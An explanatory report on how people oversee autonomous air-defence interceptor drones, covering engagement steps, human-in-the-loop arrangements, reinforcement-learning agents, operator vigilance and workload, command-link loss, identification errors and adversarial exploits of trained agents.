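# Human oversight of autonomous air-defence drones: the limits of continuous monitoring and the design of shared control

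## What air-defence drones do and who oversees them

Air-defence drones, also called interceptor drones, are uncrewed aircraft that find, follow and stop hostile drones before they reach a protected place such as an airport or an air base. Demand for them comes from the spread of small, cheap drones over sites that need to keep them out. Unexplained sightings have reportedly closed several Danish and Norwegian airports for hours at a time, according to TechRadar's *Norway activates its first autonomous counter-drone system*. In December 2023 unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, and the base had to move its F-22 fighters before officials could identify the drones or their operators. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026) takes this account from a handbook by Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the US military's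 counter-drone task force.

A site that needs protection for seventeen days must be guarded at every hour. Most of the time nothing happens, but when something does appear, there are only a minute or two to respond to what could be a hobbyist, a police drone or an attack. People tire of waiting and cannot steer several aircraft at once. Software can keep watch without tiring and control several aircraft, but it lacks context. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of rapid movement near an airport's perimeter at night, which an AI system might class as an intruder but a person would recognise as the local police on a routine patrol. These limitations have led to interest in mixed teams, in which the drones mostly fly themselves and a human operator supervises them and can direct or take over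 any of them.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the use of force or electronic means to stop a target. The U.S. Army's manual on countering drones, *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), lists engagement after detection, identification and decision. The Army has since issued a newer edition (Soldier Systems, 2025). The London think tank RUSI (2024) divides the early steps more finely, into detection, classification, discrimination and cueing, which means using one sensor's report to point another sensor or a weapon at the target.

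The ground radar detects the target first. Real sites add other sensors, because each sensor has gaps. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who directs Task Force 401, told CTC Sentinel (2026) about a trial of passive radar, which detects disturbances in signals already in the air. It gives only a rough location, but that is enough for operators to know that something needs their attention. The moment of detection also determines how much time is left for every later step, as Pettyjohn, a researcher on drone defence, told Breaking Defense.

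A single radar return gives only a position. Software combines successive returns into a track with a position, heading and speed, and maintains the track when the radar briefly misses the object. Defending drones already in the air can add images from their own cameras.

Then someone has to establish what the object is and whose it is. According to the Army manual, many friendly drones carry no equipment for identifying themselves and look similar or identical to hostile ones. The operator can help here by comparing the track with known flights, looking at the camera picture, or phoning the police to ask.

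An operator can decide to engage only within the limits the commander has set. Commanders exercise most of their control beforehand, through rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and against what their people may use force. They can also delegate the authority to engage further down the chain, which is faster but, according to the Army, raises the risk of shooting down a friendly drone. Unclear orders are another problem. Ross counts clarifying what US base commanders were allowed to do among the task force's proudest early achievements, since the person in the operations centre has to act on that guidance.

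The next step is assignment, which means choosing which defender goes after which intruder. This is easy with one intruder, but a dozen must be ranked under time pressure. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) treats this choice as something for software to learn.

The drone agent, the software that chooses one drone's actions, flies the interception. *Human-Machine Teaming For UAVs* (El Moujtahid, Gottipati and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a computer will outperform a person at direct flight control, and leaves the operator to handle threat detection and interception at a higher level. Fielded equipment divides the work in the same way. Ross describes small interceptors with automatic target recognition and software that assists the pilot in the final approach.

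The last step is the damage check, when the operator needs to know whether the intruder has stopped flying, where it came down and which defenders still work. Army staffs are also supposed to assess the whole defence after an engagement, adjust it and pass on what they learned.

Task Force 401 treats physical force as the last resort, partly because it endangers bystanders, and many incidents should end well before it is used. Ross mentions a recent intrusion at a military installation that ended when a team found the ground control station and caught the drone's pilot.

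### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify systems by the person's role in the decision to engage. One example can illustrate all three types. A hostile drone is one kilometre from the restricted zone, the area it must stay out of. Small drones typically fly at 20 to 45 miles per hour, according to the task force's handbook, so this one will take between 50 seconds and just under two minutes to reach the zone.

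With a human in the loop, the system cannot engage until a person approves. The defending drone closes in on its target, sends the operator a camera picture and a request to engage, and keeps following until the operator answers. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. As the drone closes in, the screen shows that an engagement is coming, and the operator has perhaps twenty seconds to cancel. With the human out of the loop, the system engages and nobody can stop it. People control it only beforehand, when they draw the zone, set the rules and switch the system on.

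The first two arrangements differ in practice when the operator does nothing. If an operator in the loop is distracted by a telephone call, a hostile drone might get through because the system waits for approval. A distracted operator on the loop might not stop the system from shooting down a police drone. Designers choose which error they would rather risk, depending on what they are guarding and who else uses the sky.

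Military orders also set a weapons control status, which is easily confused with this setting. The Army manual lists three. Under "weapons free", a unit may engage any drone that it has not positively identified as friendly; under "weapons tight", only those it has identified as hostile; under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a superior's order. The status governs which targets are permissible, whether a person or a machine decides to fire. The two settings still interact. An unidentified police drone is a permissible target under weapons free but not under weapons tight, so in a system with a human on the loop, the status may determine whether the system fires, before the operator has looked at the target.

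One system can also have different levels of human oversight at different steps. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' summary of the task force's handbook, automation handles routine work such as tracking objects and cueing sensors, while people choose what to engage, though machines are expected to have more latitude in combat than at home. The word "autonomous" alone therefore doesn't show which steps need human approval. TechRadar describes the system that Norway has installed at an air base near Trondheim as able to detect, identify and neutralise small drones "without human intervention". That phrase doesn't make clear whether the system is allowed to engage without human approval or is only technically capable of it.

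Larger numbers of drones also push people from piloting into supervision. US civil rules forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, and *GURU* (2026), which includes a design for supervising teams of aircraft, starts from the observation that directly controlling each vehicle becomes impractical as the number of vehicles grows. Instead of piloting continuously, the person sets the mission's intent and constraints, handles exceptions and gives authorisation. It is a legal as well as an engineering question whether someone in that position still has meaningful human control, meaning enough understanding, time and authority to answer for a use of force.

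### How a drone agent learns

Engineers can write a drone agent's rules by hand, such as flying towards the intruder or cutting across its path, or they can use reinforcement learning, which trains the agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step the agent receives an observation (the set of numbers that describes what it can sense), picks an action, and then receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. An episode is one complete run, from the starting positions to a win for one side, and training takes thousands of episodes.

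The agent does not simply grab the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Islam and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for their airport drones. At that value, a reward counts for a little over a third as much if it arrives a hundred steps later, so an interception at the end of a long chase still matters at the start.

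Their agents learn by estimating Q(s, a), the return that would follow from taking action a in situation s. After every step, the learning algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the best next action. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q. During training, the agent also acts at random, in every step at first and eventually in 5% of steps, because otherwise it would never discover what it had not tried. A neural network holds the estimates. This variant is called D3QN, for "dueling double deep Q-network". "Double" means that one network picks the next action and another scores it, which counters a tendency to overestimate. "Dueling" means that the network splits each estimate into the value of the situation and the advantage of one action over the others.

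Training several agents together is harder than training one. The other drones around each drone change their behaviour as they learn, so a move that worked earlier in training may fail later. Each drone also sees only part of the scene, and the designer has to find a reward that makes them cooperate. El Moujtahid and colleagues list these among the field's standing difficulties. The airport project uses a common remedy, centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the agents learn from pooled experience and then each acts only on its own observations.

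### The airport simulator

In the airport project, AI Redefined (a Montreal software company), Thales (the defence manufacturer), JACOBB (a Canadian AI centre) and the University of Alberta built a simulated airspace in which people and drone agents defend an airport together. They used it to compare ways of teaching the agents and to test whether the mixed team does better than people or agents alone.

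The defending, or blue, team has five fixed-wing drones, a ground radar and a ground control station. The attacking, or red, team has one drone. Everything happens on a two-dimensional map of 6,000 by 6,000 metres. The drones fly at up to 10 metres per second, and a defender must come within 10 metres of the intruder to stop it. Defenders therefore cannot catch up with an intruder flying at full speed, so they have to anticipate where it is going. The radar scans once a second and misses the intruder 5% of the time even within range. The designers also added errors to the positions it reports, on the advice of air-defence experts.

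Islam and colleagues use two versions of the scenario. In both, the defenders start at random points in a circle with a 200-metre radius near the restricted zone, and the intruder starts in a similar circle about a kilometre away, or roughly 100 seconds of straight flight. In the simple version, the intruder follows three fixed waypoints towards the zone. In the complex version, it passes through a single waypoint that the simulator picks at random for each episode, so the defenders cannot memorise one route.

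The simulator gives each drone agent twelve numbers, made up of four distances at the current time step and at each of the two before it. Two of the distances are to the intruder along the map's two axes, if a sensor has detected it, and two are to the centre of the restricted zone along the same axes. The agent can infer movement from changes between time steps, but it cannot directly perceive the other four defenders.

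The learning agent has two actions, turning the simulated drone one way or the other. The drone also has controls for its speed, camera, radar and means of stopping an intruder, but the agent does not operate them, and it has no action that would amount to holding fire.

The reward is +1 if any defender stops the intruder and −1 if the intruder enters the restricted zone. Since either comes only at the end of an episode, a beginner would fly about for a long time with nothing to learn from. The designers therefore add a shaping term, a small reward at every step in proportion to the distance closed:

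shaping reward ∝ dₜ₋₁ − dₜ

where dₜ is the distance between the defender and the intruder at step t. A drone that gets closer gains and one that falls back loses. Islam and colleagues rely here on a known result that shaping of a certain form leaves the best policy unchanged, although that result requires the discount factor inside the difference, and their printed formula omits it.

The operator sees the map from above, with the drones, their detection ranges and any intruder the sensors have found. The operator clicks on a drone to select it, then clicks again to set a waypoint. The drone flies to the waypoint under the operator's control, and its agent resumes control once no waypoints remain. The operator can also pause the simulation, which will not be possible at a real airport.

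The simulation is simplified, and its designers acknowledge that the single enemy and the free, perfect communication between defenders limit what their results can show. For the study of oversight, the omission of identification matters more, because that is the step where people have most to contribute. The only aircraft besides the defenders is the enemy. The defenders could not use any of the twelve numbers to tell a police drone from an attacker, and the reward would lead them to pursue either. A more recent perimeter-defence simulation, *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), adds birds and civilian drones to the airspace and gives the defending agents, which run on language models, an image of each contact. A defender that touches any contact destroys it and is permanently out of action, so mistaking a civilian drone for an intruder destroys that drone and loses a defender.

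## Why people cannot watch every drone all the time

At any site with more than a few drones, four limits prevent people from watching every drone continuously and stepping in whenever one goes wrong, which would be the most direct form of oversight. Intruders arrive faster than a person can look at everything on the screen, and attention fades during long, uneventful watches. Staffing one post around the clock takes several people, and an operator cannot correct a drone that has stopped receiving commands.

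### The time budget

An intruder 900 metres from the restricted zone would arrive in 90 seconds at 10 metres per second, the top speed in the airport simulator, and in 18 seconds at 50 metres per second. An operator might have 150 aircraft on screen, perhaps 100 attackers (as in a simulated attack described in a later section) and 50 defenders. Looking at each one for two seconds would take 300 seconds. In that time the intruder could fly three kilometres at the lower speed and fifteen at the higher.

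| Intruder's speed | Time to cover 900 m | Aircraft the operator can look at | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 90 s | 45 | 30% |
| 20 m/s | 45 s | 22 | 15% |
| 50 m/s | 18 s | 9 | 6% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because the defenders still need time to stop the intruder after the operator sees it. Suppose the defenders wait at the edge of the zone, fly as fast as the intruder and want to meet it 300 metres out. At 10 metres per second, the intruder takes 60 seconds to reach that point and a defender takes 30, so the operator has 30 seconds to notice the intruder, identify it and send a defender. At 50 metres per second, the operator has six seconds, which is enough time for three glances.

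Attacking drones are getting faster. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones at Ukraine in June 2026 and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026). In mid-November, Ukraine's prime minister warned that the month's total could reach 6,500 (Myronyshena, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*, 2026). The actual number was probably well below that. An unofficial newsletter tally counted about 2,800 in night-time attacks (Owl Insight, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, 2026).

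Faster drones get past the defences more often. In one week of late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, which are long-range attack drones, and neutralised 91% of Russia's other drones. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counts 255 jets that Ukraine failed to shoot down, compared with about 70 other drones that it failed to neutralise. Human reaction time explains at most part of this difference, because in October Ukraine was not yet mass-producing interceptors designed for jets.

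In practice, software would sort the aircraft and alert the operator to the ones that matter. This would save a great deal of time, but the operator would then see only the aircraft the software selected, which is weaker oversight than watching them all.

### Attention during a long watch

On most days no intruder comes, but the operator still has to keep watching. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers looking for German submarines missed more and more of them as their watches went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, points out that the observers had extensive training and obvious reasons to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

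Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial one step per second and report when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in twenty minutes. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments repeatedly found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Typically, at least half of the loss comes within 15 minutes, and performance levels off after 20 to 35 minutes.

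A half-hour break restored performance completely. In one version of the test, participants watched a second display on which an aircraft entered a "danger zone", and Mackworth told them to expect more signals while it was there. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, this warning did not improve their performance. A telephone call during the watch did help, and so did telling people how well they were doing. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) contrast both with simply urging people to pay attention, which did not work.

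Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines during a long watch. Observers may become less able to tell a real signal from the background, or they may start to demand more evidence before reporting anything. Someone who has seen no intruder for a week has good reason to expect none, and may let a doubtful blip pass. People may also look away or daydream, which is hard to distinguish in the data from the other two explanations.

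If operators miss intruders because they expect few, drills with practice intruders should help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives some evidence for this, citing several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals still detected more of them after they became rare. If the problem is sensitivity, shorter watches look like the better remedy.

Having more to watch does not reliably keep people alert. In several experiments from the 1960s, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed signals throughout. In another from that period, people monitored three displays and their performance declined from the first signal. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025), 123 people did a driving task while responding to targets. Their performance declined on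 some measures within about 12 minutes, and the pattern depended on how fast the targets came.

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to a drone operator's shift. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), people supervised four simulated drones for four hours. Software did most of the work and needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half of the time. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* describes them checking their phones, reading and getting up for snacks. They spent 11% of the time working in the simulation, although it required their input for only about 5%.

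Some people performed well despite being distracted for long periods. The best performer was also the most attentive, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower while distracted for almost a third of the session, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. The runner-up looked back at the screen periodically, often enough to assist the software when necessary.

This is good evidence that a supervisor need not stare at a screen for four hours. But occasional checks work only if the operator's chance to act lasts longer than the gap between looks. Someone who looks up once a minute will always catch an intruder that takes 90 seconds to arrive, but will miss one that takes 18 seconds seven times out of ten.

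### How many drones one operator can handle

Even an alert operator can handle only a limited number of drones at an acceptable standard. This number, called fan-out, is usually estimated from two times that Olsen and Goodrich helped to define in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a drone performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then has to spend on it.

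fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. During the 60 seconds when the first drone needs no attention, the operator can attend to four others for 15 seconds each. This leaves no time for answering the radio or ringing the police about an unidentified aircraft.

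The estimate also holds only if the drones need help one at a time. In an attack, all five may need it at once. The last one would then wait a minute, during which an intruder flying at 50 metres per second would cover three kilometres.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added such waiting times to the estimate. In their simulation, the number of drones that one person could control dropped by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators lost track of the situation and didn't notice that a drone needed help. Even when the system ran itself and the operator handled only exceptions, capacity was 36% lower than the simple estimate. These reductions would cut the five drones in the example to three, or to fewer than two in the worst case.

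*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, also finds the older estimates too optimistic, partly because neglect time reflects both what the robot can do and what the person does, without separating them. For example, an operator may leave a drone alone for a minute because it is flying well or because three others are in trouble.

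The number of drones on the screen also changes as some crash, run low on battery or join late. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied this with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7.

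When the swarm shrank slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to rate their workload the same as or higher than if the swarm had stayed the same size. When the swarm grew slightly, they tended to rate their workload the same or lower. These differences disappeared when the swarm changed by eight drones or more, but people then became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases.

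For air defence, this suggests that operators get little immediate relief when a few drones leave the screen, and make more mistakes when a wave of new ones appears. This is tentative, because the participants were not trained operators and the effects of small changes were modest. Hunt and colleagues also note that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving people with the harder work of assigning tasks and handling new problems.

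### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence that one person can supervise far more than five drones comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

In November 2021 their team sent small drones and ground rovers into a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The robots searched buildings for information and then tried to find and secure a high-value target. A single commander directed them from a room with no view of the town, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Two of the system's developers took turns as commander. The team collected data in twelve shifts, four of them with simulated robots only.

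Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these readings to estimate their workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commanders to rate their own workload, stress and fatigue.

Only 377 of the 12,181 estimates (3.1%) crossed the overload threshold, in eight of the twelve shifts. These came in bursts. One day the team launched as many robots as it could in front of visitors, and 16% of the estimates from that period were above the threshold. The longest unbroken stretch of overload, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came the next day, when the data network was failing. The commanders still completed their missions.

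They managed this because they rarely dealt with individual robots. They loaded a prewritten mission plan, released it phase by phase, and gave general orders, such as surveying a building or returning to the launch area. Software chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, who led the workload research, compares the commander to an American-football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

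The work became much harder when the commanders could not use plays. In one early shift, the software was assigning both real and simulated drones, so a commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand. He or she knew that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area, and recalled feeling "red lined". When commanders had to choose vehicles one at a time, they had no attention left for higher-level tasks, which one of them described as being "stuck in the mud".

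OFFSET showed that one person can supervise more than a handful of robots. Its missions succeeded in high winds, with unreliable equipment, over shifts of up to three and a half hours. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, is therefore low when drones need frequent individual attention, and better autonomy can raise it.

The results apply only partly to air defence. Four minutes of overload did little damage to a search that took hours, but a fast intruder could arrive in a fraction of that time. Identification was also easy for the robots, because printed tags stood for the hostile fighters, bombs and civilians, and software looked up each tag in a table. Adams and colleagues expect that a system with less certain recognition could raise the commander's workload, and air defence involves such uncertainty when an attacker must be distinguished from a police drone.

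On the main days with one commander, the swarm had between 81 and 93 physical robots, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. The workload estimates also have errors in both directions. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload with a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Stress, however, raised the commanders' heart rates and probably made some estimates too high.

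OFFSET shows that one person can direct about a hundred robots by giving up watching each one. This supports supervising at a higher level, but it leaves open who would notice when a single drone is about to make a mistake.

### Staffing a post at all hours

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, without allowing for illness or holidays. If each person works 44 weeks a year, it takes five. If two people share each shift and relieve each other every half hour, a practice Mackworth's results support, it takes ten.

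At a fan-out of five, the 50 defending drones in the earlier example need ten operators at any moment. That means employing 50 people, or 100 if operators are relieved every half hour, which is two people for every drone. Longer shifts require fewer people but make the attention problem worse. Operators of the US Air Force's Predator drones have worked shifts of up to 12 hours, according to MIT News.

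Supervising at a higher level takes fewer operators, but it still takes other staff. The OFFSET commander worked with colleagues who changed batteries, ran the software that assigned the robots, monitored safety and relayed instructions.

Ukraine's experience gives a sense of how heavy the workload can be. Its forces intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October 2026, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). These included 4,455 older Shaheds, similar drones and decoys, and 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds, together about 230 a day. Ukraine also neutralised more than 43,000 smaller tactical drones, nearly 1,400 a day.

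Interceptor drones now do much of this work. One model, the Bullet, brought down 1,200 Shaheds in a month, or 40 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026). *A war of drones* reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% between February and March. If every sortie needed the same amount of an operator's time, Ukraine would have needed about 50% more operators within a month.

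These figures count drones, so they measure the demand on crews, not the size of the crews. That demand is uneven. In November the largest attack in Owl Insight's tally had 707 drones and the smallest had 96, with an average of about 214 a day. A force with enough operators for an average night would have less than a third of those it needed on the worst night. If it kept enough for the worst night, most of them would spend most nights watching quiet screens, and people's attention fails when little is happening.

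### Losing the command link

An operator who is awake, attentive and looking at the right drone still needs a working radio link. The drone has to send its position and camera picture, the operator has to decide, and the command has to travel back. The operator can only prevent an engagement if

delay to the operator + time to decide + delay to the drone < time until the engagement

In the earlier example, a human on the loop has twenty seconds to cancel. If the drone's warning and the operator's reply each take eight seconds to arrive, the operator has four seconds to decide. If the warning takes thirty seconds, the drone engages ten seconds before the operator receives it.

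Delays of that size occur in practice. OFFSET used a mobile data network, and at one point the robots' reports reached the commander at least half a minute late. The commander knew the displayed positions were wrong but kept giving orders, and said afterwards, "We were flying blind." After half a minute, a drone flying at 10 metres per second can be 300 metres from its displayed position, and one flying at 50 metres per second can be 1.5 kilometres away.

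In the windy shift with the longest overload, the commander launched the drones at 13:31, but the display received no updates from them. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began falling out of the sky. Colleagues pressed the commander to recall the rest of that model. The commander was capable and knew what was wrong, but could not issue orders until the updates returned, and began the recall only at 13:37, about six minutes after launch.

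Nobody was attacking that network, but an enemy can jam one by transmitting noise on its frequencies until the receivers cannot pick out the real signals. The defenders' own jammers can do the same if they use those frequencies. More drones also put more traffic on the link. When a second team's robots joined the exercise, the extra data made the commander's display slow to respond.

Once a drone loses its link to the operator, it can only follow the rule its designers gave it for that case. A system with a human in the loop may let an attacker through, and one with a human on the loop may engage with nobody able to stop it. A distracted operator creates the same risks, but jamming lets the enemy choose when they occur.

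## Why the drones cannot be left to decide alone

Letting the drones do the whole job would remove the need for people to watch every one, and in late 2026 they can already do most of it. The objections to full autonomy mainly concern the decision to engage. Better data would answer some of them, but nobody has yet found a reliable defence against opponents who study a trained agent and adapt to it.

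### What interceptors do by themselves

In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that a new interceptor had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions*, the operator watches targets move in real time, selects one and orders the strike. The system then guides the drone to the target, recognises the target as a Shahed and locks on. Fedorov said 95% of the process is automated, a figure that describes the division of work and not the hit rate. The remaining 5% includes choosing the target and ordering the strike, so a human is still in the loop.

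Ukraine's interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, roughly one for every four sorties, according to Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. They accounted for over 70% of the Shaheds destroyed around Kyiv that month. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) cites the Air Force as saying that they accounted for about 30% of all drones destroyed across the country. These figures predate Fedorov's announcement, so they probably reflect the skill of human crews more than the quality of the software.

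Ukraine's defences stopped 80.2% of attacking drones in December 2025 and 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, 2026). Against jet-powered drones, the rate reached a record 84% at the end of September (NV, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026) and was about 80% in early December. These rates combine interceptors with other defences, including jamming. They also count only hostile drones, so they cannot show how often a system would attack a friendly or civil aircraft by mistake.

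### Missing context and mistaken identity

Islam and colleagues advise against full automation of critical defences, partly because software lacks the context to recognise a police patrol at night. This is a fair objection to their system, but the problem depends partly on what data the software receives. If the police sent their patrol routes to the airport's system, the software would have information that nobody might have given the operator. People still have an advantage in cases that nobody prepared for. An operator can ring the police station, learn that an officer has just launched a drone to look for a missing child, and call off the interception. Software that reads messages and interprets pictures should narrow this gap, so missing context is a good reason for caution now but a weaker reason for a permanent rule against full automation.

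Uncertain identification is harder to fix, because even very accurate software raises many false alarms where almost every drone is harmless. Suppose it labels 99% of hostile drones as hostile, but also 1% of harmless ones. If 1,000 harmless drones and one hostile drone fly near an airport in a year, the software will flag about ten harmless drones and one attacker. If it engaged every drone it flagged, about ten out of eleven engagements would be wrong. On a night with 200 attacking Shaheds and 20 friendly drones, the same software would correctly flag about 198 attackers, and it would flag a friendly drone by mistake on about one such night in five.

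Shaheds are also easier to recognise than most intruders at an airport. They are large, delta-winged aircraft that no hobbyist flies, whereas a police drone and an attacker's drone may be the same commercial model. Ukraine's success in recognising Shaheds is therefore weak evidence that software would recognise intruders well at a civil airport.

### The cost of a wrong engagement

How sure the system needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the drone is hostile, engaging makes sense only when

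p × harm if an attacker gets through > (1 − p) × harm of a wrong engagement

In the airport example, a flagged drone has about a 9% chance of being hostile. Engaging it is worthwhile only if letting an attacker through would be at least ten times as bad as hitting a harmless drone. That might be true over an empty field, where a mistake would destroy a police drone, but over a crowded terminal the wreckage could also hit people.

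Wreckage can fall even when the decision to engage is correct. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that projectiles and collisions can cause uncontrolled crashes, and train their interceptor to catch its target in a net instead. With other methods, it may be better to wait until the intruder is over open ground, if there is time.

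Software can do this calculation if someone supplies the numbers. But people have to decide how to weigh a bystander's injury against damage to a runway, and somebody has to answer for that decision. They can decide in advance and write the weighting into the system's rules. A drone won't learn that weighting from being trained to chase intruders. In the airport simulator, for instance, the reward is the same wherever the wreckage would have landed.

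### Situations unlike the training

A learned policy can also fail at the flying itself when a target behaves in a way that was rare in training. Gavin and colleagues trained a pursuing drone and an evading drone against each other in simulation, then tested each pairing of pursuer and evader in 10,000 ten-second episodes. In the larger of their two arenas, the learned pursuer caught the learned evader 66.5% of the time. Two pursuers that followed simple hand-written rules caught the same evader 24.6% and 49.2% of the time.

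The order reversed when the target hovered in place. The rule-based pursuers caught it 100% and 97.5% of the time, and the learned one only 20.7%. Most of the learned pursuer's failures were timeouts. Gavin and colleagues suggest that it had rarely encountered a stationary target in training, because the evader was always trying to escape. It also had no memory of earlier observations, so it could not detect that the target was staying put. In the smaller arena, where evaders had less room and probably came close to stopping more often, the learned pursuer caught the hovering target 90.7% of the time.

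An engineer who knew about this failure could fix it in an afternoon by switching to the simple rule whenever the target stops. But such failures are hard to find before they matter, because few people would think to test whether a drone that can catch an agile, fleeing target can also catch one that isn't moving.

### Opponents who adapt

An average success rate describes how a policy performs against the mix of opponents in a test. If tactic 1 makes up a share w₁ of the test and the policy stops it with probability s₁, and so on for the other tactics, then

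average success = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

An attacker who knows the defence can always use the tactic it stops least often. Suppose a policy stops nineteen tactics 99% of the time and a twentieth only 10% of the time. In a test that uses all twenty equally often, it scores almost 95%. But an attacker who finds the twentieth gets through nine times out of ten, and can keep using it against every drone that runs the policy until someone changes the policy.

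The best evidence that strong agents have such weaknesses comes from the board game Go. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play against a frozen copy. The second program won more than 97% of its games, after training with about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training used. Human amateurs could beat the second program, but it defeated KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

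KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An agent designed to request help only when its confidence fell would have requested it too late. Extra search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. New attackers trained against each of the three defended programs could still beat it in most games.

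| Defence | Games won by the original attack | Games won by a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent | 90% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

These tests used different amounts of search, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The new attack on the first defence took only 8% as much computation as the defence itself, and the one on the second took 26%. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring.

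The defences did make attacks harder. Another new attack on the second defence won 81% of games at a moderate level of search, but only 4% when the program searched eight times as much. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so defending against a known attack takes relatively little computation. In air defence, though, engineers might learn of an attack only after it has let a drone reach the airport.

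An enemy who watches an interceptor closely enough may not need its software to beat it. Wang and colleagues could run a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and an enemy may not have that access to an interceptor, which is one reason to doubt that their result applies to drones. Without retraining, their program won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other strong Go programs. But one member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games online.

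An enemy that sends hundreds of drones a night gets plenty of practice. Russian manufacturers have begun fitting attack drones with jammers to defeat Ukraine's cheaper interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian interceptor drones demonstrated strong performance in January, says commander-in-chief* (2026) reports that Russia has also adapted by using satellite terminals and attacking in bad weather.

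Learned flying agents exploit one another's habits too. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026), a follow-up with several net-carrying pursuers, reports that the pursuers exploited the evader's tendency to avoid the edge of its permitted space. This tendency came from a penalty the designers had added to keep the evader near the centre.

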